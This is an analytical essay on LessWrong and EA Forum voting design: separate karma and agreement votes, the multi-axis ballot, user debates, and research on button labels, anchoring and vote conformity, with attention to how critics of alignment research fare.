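Readers used the new vote in different ways. One cast far more agreement votes than overall votes because they had opinions on many comments they thought were only OK. Another was slower to agree than to upvote because the thread was largely about conversations they had not heard. A third said that when two people remember an event differently, readers should upvote both for trying to sort it out and cast an agreement vote only if they have inside knowledge. Readers of a technical dispute are often in the same position, glad that someone raised an objection but unable to tell whether it is correct.

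The rarest combination of votes is for a worthless comment that everyone agrees with, so one user created an example by posting that Yudkowsky was awesome. Readers were supposed to agree with it and downvote it. Someone then pointed out that the comment deserved upvotes as a useful demonstration, though upvoting it would stop it from being an example.

### The January ballot

On 3 January 2022 the team tried a much bigger change in *Open Thread*, where jimrandomh (2022) kept the karma vote and added four more axes, along with emoji for scepticism, enthusiasm, surprise and empathy. The ballot was meant to shape the site's culture by showing anyone who hovered over the vote buttons, even people who rarely voted, what the team thought made a comment good or bad. jimrandomh called the choice of axes a first draft and asked other people for their lists.

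The highest-scoring comment in the thread, by Zach Stein-Perlman, was a complaint about the ballot. It had 47 karma and the following scores.

| Axis | Positive vote | Negative vote | Stein-Perlman's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | True | False | 4 |
| Aim | Hits the mark | Misses the point | 12 |
| Clarity | Clear | Muddled | 19 |
| Seeking | Seeks truth | Seeks conflict | 8 |

Stein-Perlman was close to hating the system, complaining that it slowed both voting and reading and that readers learned little from the scores that they would not learn from the comment. Stein-Perlman also expected to write worse comments while worrying about whether everyone would find them true, well aimed, clear and truth-seeking. The scores in the table somewhat support the complaint, since they are all positive and it is hard to say what an author should conclude from getting 12 for aim and 19 for clarity.

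Another user, MondSemmel, thought the axes overlapped too much to need separate votes and expected a finished version to have two or three. MondSemmel also disliked "seeks conflict", because voters who chose it would be accusing the author of bad motives when they might only mean to report their own reaction. That label would have been a particular problem for critics, since people can easily mistake a blunt objection to their research for hostility.

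The display also caused problems. The truth score disappeared when equal numbers of people voted "true" and "false", so an evenly disputed claim looked the same as one nobody had voted on. The scepticism emoji appeared as a grey rectangle in some browsers. Bloom received several hearts on a comment about the style of the icons and could not tell whether they meant empathy or that people loved the comment.

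The ballot had some supporters. A user called __nobody thought regulars would get little from it but newcomers could learn a lot, because a newcomer's comment usually gets no votes or a few unexplained downvotes. __nobody suggested letting newcomers turn on the extra axes for their own comments. This might have helped critics new to the field, because it is easier to act on a rating of "muddled" than on a score of −2.

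### Two votes on every new thread

The team returned to the simpler design and, after trying the two-vote system on more than fifteen threads, extended it to all new comment threads in June 2022. On 25 June, david_reinstein's (2022) *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?* proposed the same system for the EA Forum, to separate agreeing with a claim from liking the contribution. The EA Forum adopted it about two months after LessWrong. The EA Forum's team had planned a longer test in which authors opted in, but the test went slowly and the team felt it was wasting a good tool.

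Under this system, a reader can cast two independent votes on a comment. The karma vote works as before. The agreement vote has the same five states: strong disagree, disagree, no vote, agree and strong agree. That gives 25 possible combinations. The agreement vote affects neither the author's karma nor the comment's place on the page. Comments still start with an automatic karma upvote from their author, but no agreement vote. Posts have no agreement vote.

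The careful critic's comment from the earlier example had −2 karma, from four upvotes and six downvotes. If the six people who rejected the conclusion now vote "disagree" and leave karma alone, the comment has +4 karma and −6 agreement, and it moves up the page. If they both downvote and disagree, its karma stays at −2 and the critic gets a second negative score. So the new vote helps the critic only if people who disagree use it instead of downvoting.

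Ben Pace, who announced the change, had personal reasons for expecting people to do this. A user of The Motte, a debate forum that had recently left Reddit, quoted them in *Add Agree/Disagree Voting*. Pace felt freer to upvote good comments he doubted, because nobody would take his vote as a judgment of whether they were true. One of his examples was the future of advanced AI, about which many people have valuable ideas that cannot all be right. He wanted these people to get plenty of karma and visibility without LessWrong seeming to endorse their conclusions.

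Pace also felt freer to downvote people for bad behaviour, such as belittling others or failing to read what they were answering. Under the single-vote system, people who shared the offender's opinion might have thought the downvotes were meant for them too. He reported that some comments that readers would once have heavily downvoted now had positive karma and heavy disagreement. He did not link to them, to avoid drawing attention to individuals, so readers could not easily check this.

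The user from The Motte hoped for a similar effect there, because left-wing posts tended to get downvotes even when they were at least as good as the others.

One EA Forum user told the commenter who could not imagine promoting a comment they strongly disagreed with that their comment deserved an upvote for contributing to the discussion, and also voted to disagree with it. The commenter enjoyed the irony but still expected to cast both votes the same way in the vast majority of cases. Elsewhere in the thread, another user was asked for a comment that had been persuasive despite strong disagreement. They offered one by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which they had found very helpful but still strongly disagreed with.

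### Reading +8 and −9

Duncan Sabien, a frequent LessWrong author, was one of the new system's most persistent critics. He described looking at one of his own comments, with +8 karma and −9 agreement, and having no idea what the numbers meant. Here are two invented sets of votes that would each produce those scores, using the vote weights given earlier and assuming his automatic upvote is worth 2 points.

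| | Many normal votes | Two strong votes |
|---|---|---|
| Karma votes | Author +2, nine readers +1 each, three readers −1 each | Author +2, one reader +6 |
| Karma score | +8 | +8 |
| Agreement votes | Two readers +1 each, eleven readers −1 each | One reader −9 |
| Agreement score | −9 | −9 |
| Ratio on GreaterWrong | 2:11 | 0:1 |

With many normal votes, most voters thought the comment was worth having but wrong. With two strong votes, one established user liked it and another disagreed. If the comment criticised research, the person who disagreed might be the researcher. The comment's author should draw very different conclusions from these two cases, but LessWrong shows the same scores for both.

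GreaterWrong, the alternative site for reading LessWrong, shows how many people agreed and disagreed as a ratio, and gives the weighted total when the reader hovers over it. The example in its announcement of the feature was a comment with a ratio of 10:1 and a total of 19. The ratio clearly shows when a large score comes from one person. But it doesn't show how strongly people voted, so one normal agreement and one strong disagreement of 9 points appear as 1:1.

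LessWrong shows how many votes each score contains, so readers can distinguish the thirteen agreement votes from the single one. But neither site shows whether the people who upvoted a comment also disagreed with it. Scores of +8 and −9 may come from voters who thought the comment was good but wrong, or from two groups of people, neither of which thought so.

One reply to Sabien suggested an explanation for the scores on his complaint. Since he was reporting a feeling, people could upvote the complaint because they wanted the team to know about the problem, and disagree because they did not share the feeling. Sabien answered that he could work out such explanations, but that doing so took effort the old system had not required.

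### What it means to agree

Sabien also objected to the word "agree". He had wanted one vote on whether a comment was good for the conversation and another on whether its claims were true. He doubted that an agree button would teach people to distinguish what they believed from what they felt like promoting. Another user saw no difference between agreeing with a comment and thinking it true, because they took "agree" to mean that the comment was true as far as they could tell. A third mildly preferred "agree" because, like "approve", it describes something the voter does, but would have accepted hover text asking whether the comment's content was true.

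"Disagree" and "false" can mean different things, as one commenter showed with the sentence "I see a parrot". Someone who disagrees might mean that they see no parrot themselves, whereas someone who votes "false" means that the author doesn't see one. For "There are parrots in the world", the two votes mean the same thing. Criticism of research contains both sorts of statement. Someone who disagrees with a critic's claim that a proof needs an extra assumption thinks the critic is mistaken, but someone who disagrees when a critic writes that a research agenda seems unpromising to them may only be more hopeful about it.

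Users had already argued about this under the January ballot. MikkW disliked jimrandomh's "true" and "false" buttons, not wanting to call someone's honest impression false. hamnox disagreed, arguing that checking facts mattered on LessWrong and that agreement did not measure quality. John_Maxwell preferred "agree" because "true" assumes that the voter can see the matter better than the author, while Maxwell's own votes tended to be less thoughtful than Maxwell's comments. This seems a good reason for LessWrong's choice, at least in alignment research, where many voters cannot check a technical claim. But it also means that an agreement score records opinion, so a critic with a score of −9 may still be right.

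### One score for many claims

Readers have only one agreement vote per comment, even if the comment makes five claims. In an older LessWrong discussion, *agreement button*, one participant argued that a single verdict on several points encourages people to judge them all by their overall impression. Another thought readers would take "agree" to mean "mostly agree". If many people rejected just one point, a reply saying so would collect votes of its own.

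In 2022 a user tried to solve the problem by posting each claim in a comment as a separate reply, so that people could vote on them one at a time. This works, but only if authors do the extra work. Another user proposed letting readers highlight a passage and attach a probability to it. The inline reactions of 2023 provided part of this, and *In a world where we have reacts, do you prefer to keep agreement voting?* asked users whether they still wanted agreement voting alongside reactions.

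Some EA Forum users wanted agreement votes on posts too, even though posts usually make even more claims than comments. In *Feedback requested: EA Forum reactions*, one pointed out that many posts give several arguments for a conclusion, so it is reasonable to say that anyone who rejects the conclusion disagrees with the post. People who find a post too mixed can choose not to vote. Another user wanted to distinguish critical posts that the community valued and agreed with from those it valued but disagreed with. In *Forum feature update*, the EA Forum team replied to similar requests that it had started with comments largely because they were technically much easier.

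A critic's choice of format therefore affects what readers can express. Readers can upvote a comment for its argument and still vote that they disagree with its conclusion. A post making the same argument may reach more people, but they have only one vote for both judgements.

### Clicks instead of replies

One LessWrong user had liked having no disagree button. When they disagreed with a comment, they had to write a reply, and writing it made them work out exactly what they disagreed with. They expected clicking a button to satisfy the urge to disagree with less thought. An EA Forum user similarly worried in *Lauren Maria's shortform* that people could now disagree without giving a reason.

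This could be a loss for critics. A researcher who writes a reply has to say where an objection goes wrong, which lets the critic answer or concede, but a "disagree" vote gives no reason. Many of the people who click, though, would never have replied. Under the old system they would have said nothing or downvoted the comment, and a disagreement vote at least does not push it down the page. The button can also clear up misunderstandings. In *agreement button*, a participant described staying silent when they had nothing to add but "I agree", and wondered how often this left the other person thinking they were still arguing.

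Others found that two votes took too much effort. One user said that "liked" or "disliked" took little thought, but the new system made them consider the difference between two judgements on every comment. They planned to ignore the second vote if it stayed. Another often wanted to reward a comment but didn't know which button to press.

### Should agreement affect ranking?

Some people thought the team had separated the votes too completely. One commenter used to vote based on how glad they were that someone had written a comment, multiplied by how much they agreed with it. They thought this better showed what other people should read, because a comment that is probably right is more worth reading, other things being equal.

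Pace partly agreed, accepting that in a thread meant to answer a question, readers mainly want the right answer near the top. In a thread meant to explore a subject, he would rather reward new information than obvious truths. He expected readers to upvote correct answers anyway. Another reply distinguished a comment that is true from one that helps people find out what is true. A good argument for an unpopular position may be useful even if it fails.

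A compromise would have given each post's author a slider to set how much agreement counted. In one version, agreement would have affected both the order of comments and commenters' karma, but another user wanted it to affect only the order of comments under that post. Either version would have let researchers rank criticism of their own work by its popularity, which seems unwise.

A more promising idea was to let readers search for comments with high karma and strong disagreement. The user who proposed it reasoned that karma usually rises with agreement, so a comment that many people upvote despite disagreeing with it has probably taught them something. Such a search would find well-regarded criticism of popular views, even in old threads that few people still read.

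One user argued, more cynically, that because agreement votes had no effect on visibility, people who wanted their own opinions near the top still had every reason to use the karma vote instead.

### The effect on authors and readers

Sabien found the agreement scores painful as well as confusing. Seeing them on his comments made him feel strongly that he should stop commenting on LessWrong, a feeling ordinary downvotes did not give him. He would be sad to see −17 beside a comment full of true statements if the score measured truth, and if it measured how much he resembled the other users, it would permanently mark everything he wrote as coming from someone who was not one of them. When someone suggested that the system would become easier with exposure, he replied that he had been encountering it on and off for months.

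Other users had the opposite reaction. One would have been pleased with high karma and low agreement, because it would mean they had added a perspective that others valued and lacked. Another read the two scores as a complex number and found both 37+8i and 37−8i positive. A third usually felt bad about disagreement only when downvotes came with it.

These responses don't cancel out, because people who enjoy disagreement will keep commenting while people like Sabien may leave. He found writing in the thread unpleasant but continued because he thought the matter important. A newcomer whose objection has just been marked −9 is less likely than he was to stay and explain why that hurts.

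The score may also influence readers. The alignment researcher TurnTrout argued in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* that showing scores first makes it harder for people to form their own opinion. TurnTrout cited a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on a social news site. An artificial first upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no matching effect, because other users corrected them. The experiment had no separate agreement scores, so it only indirectly supports the worry that an early −9 will attract more disagreement.

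TurnTrout suggested moving the scores below the comment or hiding them for its first hour. Habryka replied that he reads perhaps a tenth of what he scrolls past and needs the karma score to choose. That is a good reason to keep karma at the top, but agreement is much less useful for deciding what to read. TurnTrout then came to favor leaving karma there and moving only the agreement score to the bottom. A developer still objected that this would add clutter and make the separation between the two scores less obvious to users, calling that separation "a really important cultural touchstone". Readers on both sites currently see the agreement score before the comment. TurnTrout's proposal would probably be better for critics, because readers would see their argument before learning that other people rejected it.

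### Sabien's single click

Sabien's alternative was a compass-shaped button, with good and bad on the vertical axis and true and false on the horizontal one. The voter would click one of the four combinations, such as good but false, and could click and hold to cast a strong vote. He thought a single click was essential, because people with two separate votes would mostly use only one.

After a few days with the new system, another user agreed that clicking in two places was annoying, but pointed out that Sabien's design had only nine states (no vote, plus two strengths for each of the four options), compared with 25 under the system LessWrong had adopted. Someone else then sketched a larger diamond around the first one, with clickable corners and regions for all 25 combinations. It would need only one click, though new users would take a while to learn it.

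A more serious problem with Sabien's version was that readers could not upvote a comment without also judging whether it was true. One user gave the example of an expert explaining an unfamiliar subject. The user would want to upvote the explanation but would not feel qualified to vote on its truth. Many readers of technical criticism are in that position. With the compass, they would have to guess or not vote, and the critic would lose upvotes that readers can give with LessWrong's clumsier pair of buttons.

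### Strong votes

Agreement votes also had the same weights as karma votes. In the thread under the announcement, one user saw a single vote take a comment to −10 agreement and called this "utterly unintuitive". During the first trial, another had expected the agreement score to show how many people had clicked "agree" and was surprised when their own click added two points. The reply was that the shared weights made the two scores comparable.

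Users on the EA Forum proposed testing a system in which every agreement vote counted as one point. One person who had asked LessWrong's administrators to remove strong agreement votes suggested, as an alternative, showing how many people had voted each way and at each strength. This person also wanted separate figures for new, intermediate and veteran users, so that veterans' opinions would be visible without having hidden extra weight.

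One argument for keeping the vote weights was that they might be more useful for agreement than for karma, because users with high karma might be better informed about the subject. But someone who earned their karma with essays on human reasoning may know little about interpretability and can still outvote a specialist who has just joined.

General objections to weighted voting also apply to agreement votes. *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* argues that weighting makes everyone treat it as common knowledge that the site's big names are right, and that this is a catastrophe even if they almost always are. A participant in *Vote power should scale with karma* accepted that votes sometimes have to hide bad contributions, but asked for evidence that steep weighting does this better than mild weighting. Agreement votes do not serve that purpose, so the usual defence of strong votes as moderation does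 not apply to them.

The EA Forum team also seems to have had doubts about strong agreement votes. When it used agreement votes to poll users about a redesign, it asked for normal votes only and promised to cancel any strong ones. Later, in *Forum feature update*, it abolished strong agreement and disagreement votes for comments on new posts. Agreement votes on those comments remained anonymous. With equal weights, the −9 in the worked example could come from eleven people disagreeing and two agreeing, but no longer from one person.

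### What users predicted

The team asked for feedback, especially in the first week or two. One user wondered what observations would count for or against the new system, and several people made predictions that could help answer that question.

Sabien expected most people to eventually stop using the agreement vote and cast only the karma vote. Another user predicted that people would use it "a ton, reliably, forever". Counting each type of vote over several years would show who was right. If people stop using the agreement vote, they will probably go back to expressing disagreement through karma, which would matter most for unpopular criticism.

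A third user would have been "extremely surprised" if karma did not rise and fall with agreement in most cases, and offered to bet on it. They expected exceptions for excellent arguments that people disagreed with, true but banal comments, comments used for actual polls, and threads with a lot of social conflict. Even if the two scores usually match, the system could still help critics, because the scores need to differ only when a good argument has an unpopular conclusion.

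Another prediction was that many people would vote to move the agreement score towards the total they thought a comment deserved, as some already did with karma. If so, a score near zero might mean only that people stopped voting once it looked about right. Testing this would require knowing the order of the votes, which the final totals would not show.

One satisfied user guessed that more than 70% of users liked the feature, and that complaints filled the thread because those users had not bothered to comment. A survey could have tested this guess.

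## What the evidence says about separating agreement from merit

LessWrong users had guessed how often people would upvote comments they disagreed with. The first public figures came from the EA Forum, which copied LessWrong's agreement voting in September 2022.

The EA Forum's team adopted agreement voting without a controlled test. It relied mostly on its impression of the comments on LessWrong and in its own trial threads. The authors who opted into the trial may not have had typical readers. When the team turned on agreement voting for all new threads, it expected to keep the feature. It promised a review in October but did not say what result would change its mind.

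### Two scores that rise together

Later that year, an EA Forum user saw a comment that had strong agreement but heavy downvotes. To find more like it, the user plotted comments' karma against their agreement scores. The two were strongly related, which did not surprise the user, although the data covered only a few months of votes.

The user found roughly four kinds of exception, in which a comment's karma and agreement scores differed. The comment that had started the search was the best example of its kind. Another group disappointed the user, who had hoped for comments so bad that they were good but found them just bad. The user also gave an honourable mention to a commenter who had seen no point in a second vote, and with whom other readers had disagreed. The user picked these comments because they were strange, so they do not show how often a good, unpopular argument gets high karma.

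One reader noticed that the comments with the highest agreement all defended someone against questions or criticism, mostly aimed at the movement's leaders or their actions. The reader thought this might be a healthy show of support but regretted that none of the comments concerned the movement's main work. Another reader pointed out that most of the top-scoring comments, good or bad, came from threads about heated controversies.

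That second remark makes the pattern less alarming for critics. A list of the highest totals will mostly contain comments from the busiest threads, and in late 2022 those were often about scandals. The totals also favour the views of long-standing users, and one participant in the discussion thought these users were more likely to defend the movement. The list doesn't show that most readers side with leaders against their critics. Finding that out would require counting the people who agreed with the criticism and with the defence in the same threads.

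### Why the scores might match

A commenter on the plot offered two explanations. The first was that people are biased and overrate the contribution of comments they agree with. The second was that truth affects both scores, because people tend to agree with true claims and true claims tend to be useful. The commenter suspected that the second explanation fit the forum better. They had also spent five minutes trying to think of ways to improve the forum's voting and found nothing promising.

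Someone else expected the number of readers to matter most. The first commenter replied that this could probably be reduced to the other two explanations, but it can't. Suppose that on every comment 80% of karma voters vote up and 70% of agreement voters agree, with each vote worth one point. A comment with ten voters on each axis gets +6 karma and +4 agreement, and a comment with a hundred gets +60 and +40. The two scores rise together in a straight line, although no comment is better or more agreeable than another.

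The same thing happens when comments do differ. Let *V* be the number of voters on a comment, *a* the average karma vote and *b* the average agreement vote, and suppose the three vary independently. The covariance of the two totals, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is then the variance of *V* times the mean of *a* times the mean of *b*. This is positive whenever people usually upvote and usually agree.

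The number of voters can greatly affect a post's karma on the EA Forum. All ten of the forum's highest-karma posts of 2022 were about the EA community, although such posts received less than a third of the forum's total karma. A later discussion on the forum gave as one reason that most voters vote up, so subjects on which anyone can have an opinion collect more points. Criticism of a technical paper collects fewer because few readers can follow it well enough to vote.

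Readership is also the easiest explanation to check. Anyone could divide each score by its number of votes and plot the averages instead, though strong votes would make the result slightly less precise. If the relationship mostly disappeared, readership would account for most of it.

It is harder to tell whether people upvote comments they agree with out of bias or because the comments are true. The site's operators could check individual ballots to see whether the people who agreed with a comment also upvoted it. But even a strong overlap would not show bias, because someone who believes a claim has a good reason to think other people should read it.

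A better test would use comments whose claims somebody could check later, such as forecasts or corrections to a calculation. If truth explains the relationship, it should be much weaker among comments that all turned out to be true, whereas bias should give popular mistakes good karma and unpopular corrections poor karma. An experiment could also give readers the same flawed argument with either a popular or an unpopular conclusion. If readers forgave the flaw more often when they liked the conclusion, that would show bias.

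An accidental and much weaker version of that experiment took place on the EA Forum in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. A new user was baffled to find their comment at −1 karma and −9 agreement, because other people had made essentially the same point about the firm without getting negative scores, and some had scored very well. Others suggested that readers had taken the comment as an attack on unconventional relationships, or as spreading a rumour, when the user had meant to raise a conflict of interest. The low scores could reflect bias against an unfamiliar critic, or they could be a fair response to less careful wording. The user resolved to spell things out in future.

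### What voters think they are voting on

Some of the relationship may come from people confusing the buttons. In the same thread, a user posted a poll as a comment, asking whether voting had got worse, and told people to answer only with the agreement buttons. The comment soon had 3 karma from 17 karma votes. The user guessed that many people still did not know which vote was which, though some may have disliked the poll.

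In *What is the most pressing feature to add to the forum?*, Nathan Young (2022) asked EA Forum users to suggest features and vote on them, using the karma vote for what the community should want and the agreement vote for what they personally wanted. Young soon returned the agreement vote to its normal use, reporting that the two had been "basically entirely correlated". This was a poor test of separating agreement from merit, since people tend to think the community should want what they want. But it suggests that a second button and a line of instructions may not get people to make a second judgement.

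LessWrong never intended its "overall" and agreement votes to be fully separate. A developer confirmed in 2023 that "overall" was meant literally, in reply to a user who had been including agreement in that vote and assumed this was a mistake. On this reading, voters may count agreement in both scores. The EA Forum's announcement described its karma vote more narrowly, as showing whether a voter appreciates a comment and thinks more people should see it.

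The difference matters for the careful critic at −2, because opponents who downvote the comment for its conclusion are following LessWrong's label correctly.

### What the name of a button changes

In 2013 the Center for Media Engagement, an American research centre that studies news and its audiences, reported experimental evidence that a button's name affects whether people reward comments they disagree with. The participants were 780 adults in the United States who matched the demographics of American internet users but were not a nationally representative sample.

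Participants gave their political views, then read one of two news articles, chosen at random. One was about a new right-to-work law in Michigan, which would let employees keep a job without paying union dues, and the other was about a lesbian member of the Republican Party. The article had eight comments below it, four left-leaning and four right-leaning. A third of the participants saw a "Like" button beside every comment, a third saw "Recommend" and a third saw "Respect". Everyone saw the same comments with the same starting counts, and the researchers recorded the clicks.

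People generally clicked more on comments they agreed with. The effect of the button's name depended on the comments.

| Comments | Effect of the button's name |
|---|---|
| Against right-to-work laws | No difference |
| For right-to-work laws | "Like" produced the widest gap between supporters and opponents, and "Respect" the narrowest |
| For gay rights | Average clicks were 1.02 for "Like", 1.13 for "Recommend" and 1.69 for "Respect", with the increase on both sides |
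| Against gay rights | "Respect" drew more clicks from supporters of gay rights, and about the same number from opponents |

The clearest result for disagreement is in the second row. With the "Like" button, the coefficient linking a reader's support for right-to-work laws to clicks on comments supporting those laws was 0.69. With "Respect" it was 0.22, a statistically significant drop. With "Recommend" it was 0.36, a drop that fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

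In the last row, the "Respect" button almost removed the link between people's views on gay rights and their clicks on comments opposing gay rights. Its effect was significantly different from that of "Recommend", but the difference from "Like" was not quite significant. The 66% increase in clicks from "Like" to "Respect" in the third row does not show that voting became less partisan, because people on both sides clicked more.

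The centre recommended that news sites use a "Respect" button. Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco (2017) were a little more careful in the journal version, *Like, Recommend, or Respect?*, writing that the "Respect" label reduced partisan clicking "in some instances" and that "Recommend" worked differently on the two issues.

This gives some support to Ben Pace's hope that people would upvote good comments they doubted, and it suggests that the word "overall" matters. But each participant had only one button, so the experiment cannot show whether adding an agreement vote works better than renaming the existing vote.

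The participants also could not downvote. The critic with six downvotes needs opponents to stop voting the comment down, and a study of extra upvotes can't be used to tell whether they would. The comments were about politics, and people spent an average of 130 seconds on them, whichever button they saw. A researcher reading an objection to their own work has more time to judge it and more at stake.

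### Votes that follow earlier votes

All of this treats votes as independent, but on these forums each voter can see what earlier voters did. TurnTrout's worry about early scores rested on an experiment on another site. *LW anchoring experiment* describes a similar test that Gwern had already tried on LessWrong in 2012, when comments and posts had a single score. After a new post went up, Gwern or another participating author flipped a coin and used a spare account to leave a comment beginning either "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "very interesting" or "not enough math". The account did not vote on the post.

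A month later, the eight posts with praise averaged 44 karma and the nine with criticism averaged 21. One very popular post accounted for much of the gap, and without it the posts with praise averaged 33. With only 17 posts, neither difference was statistically significant in a test suited to such uneven scores, so the result is inconclusive.

Gwern's planted comments were equally thoughtless and nearly identical, except that some were positive and others negative. The estimated average score was about −6 for the criticism and just below zero for the praise. Gwern concluded that LessWrong was hostile to badly argued criticism and tolerant of empty praise. Readers can reasonably expect critics to give reasons, but this result suggests they don't expect the same of people who praise a post.

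Following earlier votes isn't always lazy. In *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 198,275 votes in Wikipedia's elections for administrators between 2003 and 2013. These elections are useful to study because voters sign their votes and usually give a short reason. The researchers scored each reason for emotional intensity, confidence, specific detail and references to evidence, and subtracted points for deferential phrases such as "per above". They then looked for votes whose reasons scored lower than the reason's length and the vote's direction would predict.

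Later voters gave thinner reasons. Voting last rather than first in an election raised the measure by 0.33, or by 0.45 after the researchers accounted for stable differences between voters and between elections. The effect was stronger in close contests than in landslides, the opposite of what we would expect if voters were following the majority. When the researchers accounted for how much earlier voters had written, voting order no longer made a difference. People seem to have stopped adding evidence when they thought others had covered it.

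The elections still seem to have produced capable administrators. Those who won with many thin endorsements were about as active afterwards as the others and no more likely to lose the job for misconduct. But as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, their method cannot distinguish a voter who checked the earlier evidence and found it sufficient from one who checked nothing. They also had not yet compared their automatic scoring with human judgements.

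An agreement vote comes with no reason, so the problem is worse on the forums. If someone posts a convincing reply to a criticism and eleven readers of the reply then click "disagree" on the criticism, the score of −11 looks like eleven separate verdicts but may depend on one person's argument. The voters could all be right, but the critic should still spend more time on the reply than on the number. Chen and colleagues suggest letting voters mark whether they are adding evidence or endorsing what someone else has written, and showing the two counts separately.

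Position on the page adds another distortion. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, studied votes on answers in 120 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They modelled the chance that a vote on an answer would be positive as

sigmoid(*q* + λ*R* + ν*L* + β/(1 + *D*)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *q* is the quality of the answer, *R* is the share of earlier votes that were positive, *L* is the answer's relative length, and *D* is its rank on the page, with 1 at the top. The model learns λ, ν and β from the order in which votes arrived. A large λ means that voters tend to follow earlier voters, and a large β means that a high position helps an answer a lot. The model can then estimate how people would have voted if every answer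 had the same position and an even split of earlier votes.

In one of the researchers' invented examples, two answers each receive three upvotes, but one always appears first and the other second. The model rates the second slightly higher, at 0.486 against 0.466, because votes are harder to get in that position. A late objection low on a LessWrong page would benefit from the same correction for position.

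Liu and colleagues tested the method on real answers by comparing its rankings with the tone of readers' comments and, separately, with ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On each measure, the corrected rankings came closer than both the raw votes and an earlier correction method in about three quarters of the communities. The match was still weak. In the politics community, the rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.08 for raw votes to 0.26, on a scale where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. It is hard to know how much of the remaining gap comes from the votes and how much from using a language model as the judge.

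Communities also differed a lot. Voters on the mathematics sites followed earlier votes closely, which the researchers attribute to the fact that answers there can be proved. Voters on the politics and philosophy sites conformed less but were more sensitive to what was already popular. Alignment research contains both proofs and arguments about strategy, so a correction for these effects that suits one kind of thread might not suit the other.

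On LessWrong, high-karma comments near the top of the page presumably get more readers and therefore more agreement votes. This would make karma and agreement scores more correlated even if every reader judged merit and agreement separately.

Some people deliberately take earlier votes into account. In Young's thread, Habryka defended voting towards the score a post or comment should have, for example by downvoting a post at 200 karma that deserves 150 or upvoting a comment at −5 that deserves −2. Habryka thought this gave a better collective judgement than independent votes, but acknowledged that users disagreed about it. In the discussion of *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, Habryka also described strong-upvoting posts and comments to rescue them after an early downvote that seemed unreasonable, and often removing the strong upvote once other people had voted.

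Voting towards a target score could rescue a good objection that an angry first reader has downvoted, provided that someone with a heavy vote sees it in time. It also makes scores harder to interpret. If everyone voted this way, a comment with a hundred readers would get about the same score as one with twenty, and readership would explain less of the relationship between the two scores. Nobody knows what share of users votes towards a target.

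### LessWrong's own scores

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of LessWrong's karma and agreement scores like the one for the EA Forum, even though LessWrong had the feature first. Older studies analyzed the single score LessWrong used before. *Should you write longer comments?*, for example, compared ratings with comment length, averaging hundreds of comments for each point on its graphs. So an analysis of both scores is probably missing more because nobody has done the work than because it would be difficult in principle.

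The closest check on whether karma tracks merit comes from LessWrong's annual review, in which users vote again on older posts after they have had time to reconsider them. One user compared the review votes with the posts' karma and found a correlation of 0.36, or 0.43 without a post that voters had apparently marked down because of its author. Karma therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in review votes. Another user thought the relationship was reasonable up to about 150 karma and unclear above that, and took this as weak evidence that some posts got votes because they already had votes. These comparisons don't include agreement votes, but they suggest that karma is a rough guide to what readers will value later.

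The most informed opinion on agreement voting comes from a LessWrong developer who reviewed it in a 2023 discussion, about a year after its launch. The developer thought it helped a little to distinguish groupthink from other approval but did not contain it. In the developer's view, users still found it most natural to strong-upvote whatever they felt a tribal pull towards, and those votes still increased the author's karma and therefore their future voting power. This is one person's impression, but the developer had helped build the site and had little reason to play down one of its best-known features.

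The developer had once imagined reversing the buttons' prominence, so that the biggest and most satisfying one had no effect on an author's long-term karma and people had to click a smaller, duller one to say that a comment was worth reading. The team had not built this. The developer thought that putting the agreement vote first might not work, because people's first reaction is a general judgement that already includes agreement.

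Another idea was to make people choose a reason for each strong upvote, such as having learned something, thinking that others had undervalued the comment, or agreeing with it. Critics could then at least see whether the heaviest votes came from people who had learned something or from people who already agreed. The user who had been unsure about "overall" suggested renaming that vote "important", and asked whether the team could show different versions to different users and measure how their votes changed. Such a test would resemble the "Respect" experiment, but with real LessWrong readers, two buttons and downvotes. No results from one seem to have appeared.

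## 2022 to 2023: named reactions and reactions to single claims

A critic whose comment scores −9 on agreement learns that readers disagreed, but not who they were or which claims they rejected. Raymond Arnold proposed a way to tell critics more in *FB/Discord Style Reacts* (2019), three years before LessWrong added the agreement vote. Readers would attach small labelled icons to comments, as people do on Facebook and the chat service Discord.

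### The 2019 proposal

One problem Arnold wanted to solve was that people downvote without saying why. He didn't want to require an explanation, because he expected most people would then stop giving feedback. Writing an explanation takes effort and can start an argument that takes even more. But he thought many downvotes had one of a few common reasons, such as the comment seeming confused or making a mistake LessWrong had already discussed at length, and readers could pick a reason like that from a list. He also hoped people would use reactions to cheer for their side, which would keep some of the cheering out of karma and so out of the ranking of comments.

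LessWrong's votes are anonymous, but Arnold leaned towards showing the names of people who reacted. He saw a drawback, because visible likes are part of how people form alliances. But someone working out a complicated idea benefits from knowing who understands it, and Arnold learned more when people he trusted disagreed than when strangers did. The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which the Alignment Forum replaced, had also set a precedent by showing who liked what.

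Readers tried out the idea by posting the reactions they wished they could have left on real comments. Several would have suited disputes about research. One reader wanted a way to agree with a comment's central point while calling its logic flawed. Another wanted a reaction for claims that were true but answered something the author had never said.

Other readers opposed the whole plan. One predicted that reactions would make LessWrong more toxic, and that attaching names to them would increase the toxicity. This person avoided reactions on social media, partly because once people expect them, not reacting also sends a message. Someone with experience of chat software argued the opposite, saying that online discussions turn nasty partly because people can't see each other nod or frown, so they become more outraged until somebody notices them.

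Another commenter warned that when websites ask people to rate things on several dimensions, people give whatever they like top marks on all of them. One reply accepted this as a reason not to add an agree/disagree vote, but expected reactions to do better if they mostly expressed something other than approval. LessWrong later added the agree/disagree vote.

One writer could ignore an unexplained downvote, but an unexplained "unclear" would leave them wondering which point was unclear and what other readers had missed. Commenters then discussed letting readers highlight part of a comment and react only to that part. When Arnold later asked about this, the writer said they would prefer anonymous reactions to particular passages over named reactions to whole comments. They cared more about getting specific feedback than about knowing who had liked or disliked their writing.

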